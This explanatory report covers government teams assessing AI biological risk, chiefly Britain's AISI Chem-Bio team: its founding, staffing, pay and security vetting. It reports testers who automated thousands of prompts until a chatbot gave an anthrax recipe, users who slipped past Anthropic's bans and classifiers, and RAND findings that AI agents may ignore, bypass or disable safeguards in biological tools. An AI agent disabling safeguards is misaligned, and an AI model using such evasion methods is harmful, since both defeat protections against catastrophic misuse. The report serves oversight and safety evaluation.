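# Government teams that assess the biological risks of frontier AI

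## What these teams judge, and why governments build them

Several governments now employ small teams of biologists, machine learning researchers and security specialists to judge whether advanced AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Britain has such a team inside its AI Security Institute, the United States has one in the Commerce Department, and the European Union gives the task to its AI Office. Most of their work is testing. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with its safeguards (the protections that make it refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. Safeguard testing measures how well those protections withstand attempts to misuse the model. Either kind is called pre-deployment testing when an outside body does it before the developer releases the model.

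The teams most want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A model that can recite a great deal of microbiology may therefore provide no uplift if the same material is available in any university library.

### Dual use, and three kinds of AI system

Nearly all of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, tool or capability can serve legitimate science or cause serious harm. One example is botulinum toxin, which appears in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Several nations pursued the toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny doses of it, under the name Botox, to treat migraines, muscle spasticity and wrinkles. An assessor can therefore learn almost nothing about a person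 from a question about how the toxin acts on nerves, and a team cannot measure a model's danger simply by counting the biology questions it answers correctly.

The kind of AI system also matters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A biological AI model is a specialised system trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, to predict or design biological molecules. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Many of these specialised models are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the input correctly, often write some code, and interpret a technical output.

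An agent can take over much of that labour. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, defines an agent as a frontier model with added planning, memory and use of outside software, so that it can carry out a complex workflow by itself. The Forum sees two dangers in joining agents to biological models. An agent may help people without training use existing tools, even if it does not advance biological science. It may also help experts get better designs out of the same tools. Some of this is forecast, but the Forum cites a June 2026 assessment by RAND, an American research organisation, in which agents already managed the first steps of choosing and running biological tools. It also cites later RAND experiments which suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside the tools.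 A team that tests the chatbot and the protein model separately could pass both and miss what they can do together.

### RAND's three kinds of risk, and the evidence for each

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. She earlier built up the American government's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses. In a RAND podcast (2026), she sorts the risks into help towards making a weapon, ways around biosecurity controls, and novel biological designs. Her team planned for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. Governments spend money on this danger, though the evidence for it is still patchy, because the worst case is so large.

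Uplift, in Guerra's sense, is any help that lowers the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a weapon. Researchers have studied it more than the other two, but they have not settled how much AI provides. In a RAND exercise of 2023–24, language models made no statistically significant difference to the quality of attack plans, but the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that controlled trials have since found significantly stronger plans from people with modest scientific backgrounds. Guerra points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information is only a small step towards an attack, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, weaponise it and release it. Researchers cannot run the experiment that would settle the question. Guerra told the Financial Times, in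 a report carried by The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that nobody can test biology from end to end because nobody can let a test subject build a bioweapon.

Developers face the same difficulty. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. The company is uncertain whether they could, though people sometimes misread its statement as a finding that they are dangerous.

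The controls in the second category are mainly on materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each request against known dangerous sequences, and the fear is that AI could help someone disguise an order. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) relays a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities that current models can produce sequences that evade screening software. The Frontier Model Forum, however, cites recent tests in which upgraded screening tools detected some, but evidently not all, of the sequences that AI had reformulated or that testers had split into fragments. Even without AI, an attacker might find a supplier that does not screen orders because, as Harvard's Belfer Center notes, American screening rules do not bind the whole private market.

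The best evidence on novel designs comes from laboratory work at Stanford, where a team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any in nature. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and it is unclear how far the method would carry over to human pathogens. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks essay by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter the properties of existing viruses, but cannot invent new ones from nothing or remove the need for a supply chain. This middle position seems about right on present evidence. The essay criticises both those who expect a civilisation-ending supervirus and those biologists, some with AI expertise, who think AI will add nothing beyond what the best humans can do.

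Expert opinion leans towards worry, but experts don't agree on how large the risk is. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Guerra told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the Financial Times that there is no scientific consensus yet on how much risk AI poses in biology. He also thinks that scientists and policymakers are unprepared for it.

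### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

Trials and surveys provide little evidence of how people use these systems in practice. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. All the scientists had bypassed the company's ban on users in certain regions. According to Anthropic, no private company had previously published such evidence.

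In the first case, a platform served dozens of life scientists by routing their traffic through American servers. Anthropic's biological classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, stopped a grant application for work on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible. The applicants presented the project as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about avian influenza experiments. The classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In the third, a reseller had more than a dozen customers, one of whom used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and their aims were largely medical.

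Anthropic blocked these scientists by banning the accounts, but it did so late and only partly. The platform's operator regained access within days and began sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. The poxvirus application went through because its stated purpose was to weaken the virus. The toxin work also went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential.

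The disclosure shows that scientists with state links want frontier models enough to conceal who they are, and that a filter reading their requests often cannot tell a treatment from a weapon. It does not show that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it says explicitly that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats to which Claude is contributing. The disclosure also does not show how common such use is, because the company picked its most notable cases. When it examined thirty days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger. That is a decent reason, but it means outsiders cannot check the account.

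### Why a developer's own tests may not settle the matter

Anthropic found these cases by itself and reported them, which raises an obvious question: why should a government duplicate the work?

One reason is that developers profit from finding their own models safe enough to sell. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and interpret the results. This can bias the findings even if nobody cheats, because biological tests leave a lot of room for judgement and people tend to favour the answer their employer needs. Anthropic was cautious with Claude Fable 5, launching it with broad restrictions on dual-use biology while the evidence was still uncertain. But safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary, as the Belfer Center observes, so Anthropic could have chosen otherwise, and so can its competitors.

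Developers also lack secret intelligence about hostile actors. How much a capability matters depends on who would use it and what they already have. A group with trained microbiologists and a single unsolved problem is a very different user from a lone amateur, and an intelligence service may know that such a group exists when no company does. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic had to reason from an institutional affiliation in a grant application. A government could compare that affiliation with whatever it knows about the institute. But Anthropic argues, correctly, that AI providers see real-world use that governments cannot, so a public team needs to talk to the companies as well as read intelligence reports.

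The last reason is that deciding how much legitimate research a country will hinder to reduce a small chance of catastrophe is a matter of public policy. A company can make that decision for its own product but not for its rivals, for DNA suppliers or for other countries, and voters cannot remove the company if it chooses badly. RAND's August strategy (2026) calls for detection systems that depend on shared infrastructure, which no single company, agency or nation could build. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are undergoing review for serious national security risks. Even a developer can accept much of this. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) lists catastrophic-risk testing and the licensing of evaluators among the functions that Congress might choose to take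 on.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these assessments to developers, who know their models best. They have the training data, the usage records and the engineers, and they can start testing months before outsiders get access. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument on behalf of its members, who have an interest in it, but the argument is still sound. Companies also bring in specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, so government testing is not the only alternative to companies assessing themselves. What governments know can also be badly out of date. At a 2025 roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, a participant said that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

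This is a strong argument for giving public teams early access to models and to the people who built them. It is a weaker argument for leaving the judgement to developers, and it doesn't support doing so for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Guerra's team tested several and found that they were quite comparable in capability to frontier models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. Once such a model is released, its developer can no longer enforce any controls on it.

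The other objection is that official attention will lead to too much restriction. Biologists have reason to fear this because their field depends on open data, and limiting public access could slow the search for cures, as Axios notes. The Financial Times found that Anthropic's Fable hands most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, a practice that must affect many people with no interest in pathogens. Guerra proposes tiered access, which would let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. That would help, but someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and a scientist at a small or less prestigious institution might wait longer than one at Stanford. Still, the fear is about what officials do with an assessment. A competent public team could also find that a restriction achieves nothing, and a government would probably believe that more readily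 from its own staff than from the company that wants the restriction lifted.

### Existing authorities, vetting and classified information

Most governments that set up one of these teams already have a national technical authority for at least one security field, meaning the body they designate as their source of expert advice on that field. Britain's authority for cyber security, for example, is the National Cyber Security Centre. These bodies tend to have advantages that a new team lacks, including long-serving specialists and established relations with the intelligence services.

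Much of what they know is classified, meaning a government restricts access to it because disclosure could damage national security. To see it, a person must pass security vetting, which typically checks identity, criminal record, finances and foreign connections, and is more intrusive for more sensitive material. Britain's main vetting levels are Security Check and Developed Vetting. An AI team may need classified intelligence to know which threats to test for. Its own results can also be sensitive, since a precise account of where a model helps with a weapon would be useful to someone trying to make one.

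Any such team has to consider what skills it needs, how secrecy affects its work, and how it relates to the state's existing technical authorities. Participants at the Washington roundtable stressed tacit knowledge, the laboratory know-how that people acquire by doing and seldom write down. Few machine learning researchers have any. Some participants wanted public findings for accountability and protected channels for sensitive details, but vetting takes time and narrows the pool of recruits, and secret findings cannot reassure the public. The existing authorities may hold the laboratories, intelligence and legal responsibility that the team lacks, and they may not welcome a newcomer.

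## Britain's Chem-Bio team: how it was founded and whom it hires

Britain's Chem-Bio team belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with a lot of money and almost no technical staff. It hired machine learning researchers first and relied on outside partners for much of its biology. The earliest clear evidence of a biosecurity expert on its own staff dates from mid-2024.

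### From taskforce to institute

According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. When he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to take the job.

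Eleven weeks later, Hogarth had a team with over fifty years of combined experience in frontier AI. He announced this on 7 September in the first progress report of the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Some recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profit safety groups. Of the new recruits, he wrote most about two machine learning academics: Yarin Gal, who became research director and kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who helped plan the research. The advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, along with the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security.

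Hogarth named no biosecurity specialist among the recruits or advisers. The closest was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner, whom he wanted for her view of how AI affects everyday medicine. This is a little odd, because the same report opened with two examples of the dangers he was hiring people to assess, and one was biology. Some unnamed staff may have known about biosecurity, and the intelligence officials on the board presumably had colleagues who did.

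Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 3 in June to 150 at the end of October and 168 the following January. This can't have helped the team hire biologists, since a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory would have added nothing to the total. The measure was reasonable for a body whose main difficulty was getting AI researchers to join the government, but a biological assessment also needs expertise in biology.

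Partners supplied much of the other half. RAND was among the first, in September. By 20 October the Taskforce had also signed up Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in the physical and life sciences, and Faculty, a British AI company, among others, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). CFOtech UK describes Faculty's task as measuring how far language models could improve a novice bad actor's capabilities, which is close to the definition of uplift. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted eleven partner organisations and listed biosecurity among their specialities. Buying in expertise was a sensible way to start a few weeks before an international summit, but a department without its own virologist is badly placed to check a contractor's work in that field.

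The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October that the work would continue in an AI Safety Institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the Technology Secretary, Donelan (2023), described it to a House of Lords committee chair as a more permanent structure. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) named two workstreams for testing misuse, one on cyber attacks and the other on chemical and biological capabilities. By February 2024 the Institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing. By May it had over 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), and had published its first Chem-Bio results, from tests on publicly available models.

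The AI Safety Institute's *Research Engineer* (2024), a recruitment notice from July 2024, lists two workstream leads, one with a PhD in biotechnology and several years in management consulting and venture capital, and the other a biosecurity expert. Under them was a senior research scientist who had worked in both machine learning and the chemical and biological sciences. The team therefore had its own biosecurity leadership about a year after Hogarth arrived, perhaps somewhat sooner. Outside contractors still wrote some of the questions and tasks, and in August the department invited bids to supply more in a tender notice, DESNZ and DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024).

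Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the Institute would study, promised a partnership with Dstl, the defence ministry's science organisation, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change". That was more or less true for the Chem-Bio team, since weapons had been one of the Institute's two misuse priorities for a year, but colleagues who studied the social effects of AI had more reason to worry.

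The senior people mostly stayed on as the body changed its name three times in under two years. Hogarth remained chair. Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety, went on to run the Institute's research unit as deputy director and then became chief strategy officer, according to his UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

### The size of the team

The best figure for the Chem-Bio team's size comes from AISI's job notice *Workstream Lead, Chem Bio*, which describes a team of "around 20 people". A job site posted the notice on 7 July without a year, but it must be from 2025. It calls the employer the AI Security Institute, which rules out 2024. It also offers a base salary of £71,525, while by July 2026 the Institute was offering £74,605 for posts at that level, which rules out 2026.

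AISI later reissued the notice as the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, now seeking someone to "co-lead" the team. The salary had risen to £74,605, and the team was still listed as "around 20". That figure may have been carried over from the first notice, so it adds little evidence of the team's size. Twenty is a reasonable estimate for mid-2025 but is doubtful now, because in summer 2026 the team told applicants that it would "hugely scale" its research over the following twelve months. The whole Institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by Malaysia's The Star.

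### What each profession adds to one judgement

The Institute's recent notices all list the same mix of staff, without giving numbers for each: machine learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists and bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy, and some generalists. A team might need all of them if, for example, a company is about to release a model and ministers want to know whether it would let a biology graduate with no training in virology do work that normally takes a virologist years to learn.

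The first step is to decide which tasks to test, which is mainly a job for the biosecurity and policy specialists. A model that helps only with the easy steps of making a weapon changes very little. In an older job notice, *Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sought someone to define thresholds, meaning the AI capabilities that would indicate increased risk. A team without such people will tend to test whatever is easiest to score. It could correctly report that a model does very well in microbiology exams, but ministers still wouldn't know whether the model helps with the hard steps of making a weapon.

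The virologist turns the chosen steps into questions and experiments, writes the marking scheme and reads the answers. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the job described in the AI Security Institute's notice, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, includes telling scientifically meaningful output from output that only sounds plausible. A marker who doesn't know the field may flag as dangerous a protocol that would fail, or miss an unremarkable-looking correction that would have saved a real project.

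The Star reports that four AI experts at the Institute asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A biologist typing questions by hand would probably have recorded the refusal and concluded that the safeguard worked. But the AI experts, led by a 25-year-old computer scientist, could establish only that the safeguard had failed, and a bacteriologist would have to judge whether the recipe would work.

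The machine learning researchers play a similar role in capability evaluations through elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model with better prompts, extra software tools or further training. If they do it badly, the model gets a low score that is falsely reassuring. This error is particularly dangerous because the biologist cannot tell from the score that a more skilled tester would have got a higher one.

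Software engineers make it possible to run the same test on each new model. When researchers each write their own scripts, they get results slowly, and nobody can safely compare them. Speed matters more here than in most government science. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the Institute published its findings about hacking six days later, and a biological team has to keep to the same release calendar.

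None of this yet measures uplift, which depends on how people use the model. A model may be able to give the right answer, but a novice may fail to ask the right question or may misread the reply. Behavioural scientists therefore run trials in which only some participants have the model. A notice that the AI Safety Institute issued before it was renamed lists online studies and randomised trials in real laboratories, and includes detecting participants who cheat or make little effort. This detection can decide the result, because if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot at home, the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the danger.

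The graduate might also use a specialised biological AI model, so the team also needs somebody who understands such models. A protein that looks excellent on a computer may do nothing in a test tube. In its job advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute wants the successful candidate to check computer predictions against published experiments and expert opinion, and to use outside laboratories where appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum has warned about AI agents that use biological tools, so putting this person in a separate unit would be a mistake.

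Finally, policy specialists have to explain what findings such as benchmark scores mean and turn them into advice that a minister or a company can act on.

One specialist's mistake can ruin the whole judgement, and the other members often cannot see it. An engineer, for example, cannot tell that the marking scheme is wrong. This is a good argument for seating the professions together, where they can question each other daily, rather than collecting separate reports from consultants. Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. With twenty people spread over six or seven professions, some professions have only one or two members, so a single resignation could leave the team without expertise in virology.

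### Which skills were scarce in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the team was recruiting a programme manager, a virologist and a biological-models scientist. Applications closed on 19 July for the first role and on 6 September for the other two. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also wanted an engineering lead. That notice is undated, but it describes the same plan for a dedicated engineering group as AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, which was still open in the autumn.

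An employer is probably struggling to hire if it advertises for the same skill year after year, leaves a post open for months, or drops a requirement it would obviously have liked to keep. An advertisement alone proves only that the employer wants somebody, and a growing team will advertise plenty of posts it can fill easily.

Specialists in biological models appear to be the hardest to find. The Institute advertised for one in May 2024, at a salary of £135,000, in the AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*. Before it was renamed, it also advertised for someone to lead this work, in the AI Safety Institute's *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*. It advertised for a specialist again in 2025, in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, and the workstream lead it sought that July would also run research on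 specialised models. The 2026 notice is at least the fifth in a little over two years. Some of these posts may be new and others may replace people who left, but in either case the Institute kept needing more of these specialists than it had.

AISI requires candidates to have worked directly with biological models, to be able to train or adapt them, to write maintainable code, and to know enough molecular biology to judge whether an evaluation is scientifically valid. Few people have both the computing and the biology skills, and drug companies and AI laboratories presumably want to hire them too.

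By July 2024 the team also wanted an engineering lead to mentor and develop its engineers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later advertised for a senior lead to manage one to three people, in *Senior Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, and then advertised again, at £125,000, in *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*. The team was still "building" its engineering group about two years after it first looked for a lead. By June 2026, Effective Altruism's job board showed the senior software engineer post as four months old. Britain has many good Python programmers, but AISI could consider only British nationals who could pass vetting for these two posts. It also wanted the engineering lead to work on secure computers as well as ordinary ones.

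Universities train virologists steadily, and AISI says the one it hires need not be a machine learning researcher. But the virologist must also be able to follow an AI evaluation, assess dual-use risks and brief senior officials, and few can do all of this. AISI lists hands-on work in a virology laboratory only as desirable, even though participants at the Washington roundtable stressed the importance of tacit knowledge. This may matter less than it seems, because a PhD in virology usually involves plenty of laboratory work.

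The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does not require its programme manager to be a machine learning researcher. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* describes a role that involves turning "we should probably look into X" into a research plan with clear deliverables, recommending which projects to stop, and handling joint technical work with other departments. AISI would prefer someone from an AI laboratory, a biotechnology start-up or defence research who has planned projects whose results nobody knew in advance. The post suggests that the team had more questions than it could organise, a common problem in groups that have grown by hiring researchers.

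### How the pay works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, on five levels of seniority. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which AISI tells applicants is part of their ordinary pay and theirs to spend as they like. The figures below come from AISI's *Expression of Interest* for the Chem-Bio team and show the lowest offer at each level. The last column is calculated as 28.97% of the base.

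| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £40,850 | £24,150 | £65,000 | £11,834 |
| 4 | £48,540 | £36,460 | £85,000 | £14,062 |
| 5 | £63,165 | £41,835 | £105,000 | £18,299 |
| 6 | £76,475 | £48,525 | £125,000 | £22,155 |
| 7 | £76,475 | £68,525 | £145,000 | £22,155 |

At Level 5, an allowance of £41,835 raises the recruit's pay by about two thirds, from a base of £63,165 to £105,000. The department also pays £18,299 a year into the pension, which brings the package to roughly £123,300. It calculates that contribution on the base salary alone. The same percentage of the full salary would be £30,419, about £12,100 more.

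The department can pay technical staff above their civil service grade by adding an allowance to their base salary, without raising the pay band for everyone else in it. The base appears to be the ordinary civil service salary, since the department expects new entrants to join at the minimum of their pay band. AISI also places these posts outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI. An official on the same grade in a non-technical post would presumably get only the base salary.

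Under this arrangement, the starting salary at Level 5 stayed at £105,000 while prices rose, because the Institute cut the allowance by the same amount each time it raised the base. An older pay table, still in circulation in October 2025, gave a base of £55,805 and an allowance of £49,195. The notices with deadlines in the summer of 2026 gave £61,620 and £43,380, and the newest give £63,165 and £41,835. A recruit at the bottom of the level gained only about £2,100 a year in pension contributions.

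### Competing with AI companies

Solid figures for pay at AI companies are harder to find. The Star reports that many of the Institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, while workers below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. A package of $2 million, the smallest that "multimillion" could mean, is about ten times that ceiling. The comparison is rough, because such packages often include shares that employees receive over several years, and companies offer them only to the most sought-after machine learning researchers. Still, no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Hogarth acknowledged it in the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

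The comparison is probably quite different for the biologists, since a virologist who leaves a university for £105,000 may well be getting a pay rise. If so, the allowance helps the biologists much more than the machine learning specialists, whose pay was the reason for having it. Scientists who know both biology and machine learning have offers from both markets, which fits with how often AISI has advertised for them.

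The Institute tries to make up the difference by offering access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. Some of this is valuable even to people who could work anywhere. In April 2026, for example, the Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and a researcher at a rival company would not have had access to it.

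These attractions have drawn some senior people. Jade Leung led OpenAI's work on the governance of highly capable AI before she joined the Taskforce in October 2023. She became the Institute's chief technology officer the following year and now also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director in early 2024, had led safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hogarth recalls a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Neither Leung nor Irving is a biologist, but they help the Chem-Bio team indirectly because they know how companies build and test their models and because other researchers want to work with them.

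Borrowing staff costs less than outbidding companies for them. The Taskforce took two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to work on social evaluations, and in 2024 Britain and Canada agreed to open secondment routes between their institutes. The post of Chem-Bio workstream lead was open to civil servants on loan and to staff of accredited public bodies on secondment. A loan suits a specialist from a government laboratory who would not give up a permanent career for a new team, but the specialist eventually returns to the laboratory.

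The team hires from the companies it tests, which raises concerns about its independence. The Taskforce applied the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest and on the jobs officials may take after leaving. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. This was a real sacrifice, since the company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. The Institute has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which a tester under the companies' influence would be unlikely to do. But some staff call their time there a "tour of duty", and a person who hopes to work at a developer in two years has some reason to be lenient with it now, though there is no evidence that anyone has been.

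Short stays are the more practical problem. Applicants for the 2024 research engineer post were asked to commit to only twelve months. Krueger returned to academia after about six months. Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by the following February she had agreed to collaborate in some other way. An experienced machine learning researcher can learn a new set of tests fairly quickly, but a virologist who has spent a year learning how models go wrong takes longer to replace, because the successor has to spend a year learning the same things.

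## Vetting and secret work in the British team

Anyone who replaces a departing virologist has to pass security vetting as well as learn the job. The AI Security Institute's latest job notice requires Developed Vetting (DV) for appointment to the Chem-Bio team. Only a very small number of British posts need a higher clearance. In May 2026 the Institute was still advertising for one of the team's leaders, and required only a lower clearance, Security Check (SC).

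### What Developed Vetting involves

British officials mark government material OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. According to the official guidance *National security vetting*, last updated in September 2024, a person with Security Check (SC) clearance can have frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. A person with Developed Vetting (DV) clearance can have frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. A person also needs DV to see any TOP SECRET codeword material, which carries an extra restriction, typically to protect an intelligence source.

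Applicants for clearance need their employer to sponsor them. The employer first makes basic checks on identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. It then opens an application with United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting body, and the applicant fills in a questionnaire about themselves, their partner and their family. UKSV compares the answers with the employer's records, criminal records (including spent convictions), a credit reference agency's file and the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. For most SC applicants, the process ends there. The official guide for them, *SC*, mentions an interview only as a way to clear up particular points.

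DV applicants also answer questionnaires about their finances and internet use. An officer reviews their assets, debts, income and spending, including any shared with a partner, and may ask for three months of bank statements. The officer then interviews them, usually by video, for about three hours, according to the guidance page *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The interview is mainly meant to find out whether anyone could bribe, blackmail or otherwise pressure the applicant. The applicants' guide *DV* lists health, alcohol and drugs, travel, sexual history and beliefs among the likely topics, and warns that some people find the interview distressing. UKSV also questions referees and supervisors.

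Either UKSV or the department that needs the clearance makes the decision, and a department can overrule UKSV. Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns* describes the best-known recent case, in which the Foreign Office granted DV to the Labour politician Peter Mandelson although UKSV had recommended against it. Ministers had already promised, in the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime* of March 2026, to review the whole vetting system because of his case, so some of these rules may change.

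Holders must renew DV clearance at least every seven years, while SC clearance can last ten. The clearance belongs to the sponsor, so a researcher who leaves the Institute cannot simply take it to a company.

The official guides give no fixed time for any of this. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, says UKSV aims to complete 85% of DV cases within 95 days. The regulator's staff then took an average of 12 more days to assess each case. *Application process*, from HMGCC, a government engineering centre that does national security work, tells recruits to expect three to four months, which is consistent with these figures.

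UKSV has sometimes done much worse. In April 2022 it met the 95-day target in only 7% of DV cases, and by that November this had risen only to 54%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). It met its 25-day target for SC and the lower Counter Terrorist Check in 36% of cases that November. In *Vetting* (2024), Glen, a Cabinet Office minister, blamed rising demand and said UKSV had taken on more staff and was again processing new DV cases within the agreed times.

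Nobody outside government can check whether this lasted. When a parliamentarian asked in November 2025 what share of DV cases UKSV had finished within 95 days, the minister replied only that UKSV continued to meet its targets (Jarvis, *Government Departments*, 2025). He also gave no figures when asked about average times (*Vetting*, 2025) or the longest waits (*Defence*, 2026). Three to four months is therefore a fair guess, rather than a measured average, for a new recruit in 2026.

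### What the team's notices ask for

The Institute has set different conditions in different notices for the Chem-Bio team.

| Date of notice | Post | Clearance | Residence in the UK | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Technical lead, biological and chemical models | DV | Not stated | UK nationals only |
| Online in May 2026 | Workstream lead | SC | Not stated | UK, Irish, many Commonwealth and some other nationals |
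| Online in June 2026 | Senior engineering lead | SC, possibly DV | 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | UK nationals only, including dual nationals |
| Deadline 6 September 2026 | Virologist | SC, then DV | 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | Not limited to UK nationals |
| Undated, probably autumn 2026 | General notice for the team | DV | 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 consecutive months | Not limited to UK nationals |

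The last date is an inference from the pay scale, which is newer than the one in the virologist's notice.

Nationality rules differ by post. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, reserved the technical lead's job for UK nationals, and the AI Security Institute did the same for its senior engineer in 2026. In between, AISI opened the workstream lead's job to a long list of nationalities, though it would not sponsor a visa. Clearance levels have also differed by post. The technical lead, who would have reported to the workstream lead, needed DV, but the later notice for a workstream lead required only SC.

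The residence rule for DV seems to have changed during 2026. In the virologist's notice, the AI Security Institute told applicants that DV typically requires around ten years in the country. The general notice sets a minimum of five of the last ten years. The Institute may always have accepted five years in some cases and only now begun to publish the minimum instead of the usual figure. National policy would allow this, because the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gives a range of three to ten years depending on the level of clearance, and adds that a lack of residence is not necessarily a bar. The new rule is more lenient than those of two other employers. The British Army's *What are the residency requirements for Intelligence Operator* gives ten years, and HMGCC asked for the same in late 2024.

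The written clearance rule has become stricter, even though the residence rule has become looser. The general notice requires DV for positions across the team, including the kind of post that needed only SC in May. People already in the team may not all hold DV.

The last two rows of the table may not be a reliable guide for foreign applicants. Both notices end with a standard paragraph saying that the Institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, but the engineering notice, which is for UK nationals only, ends with the same paragraph. The virologist's application form also asks whether the applicant is a citizen of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The Institute doesn't explain the question, but these five countries share intelligence closely, so citizenship of one of the other four may well help.

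### Why some of the work is secret

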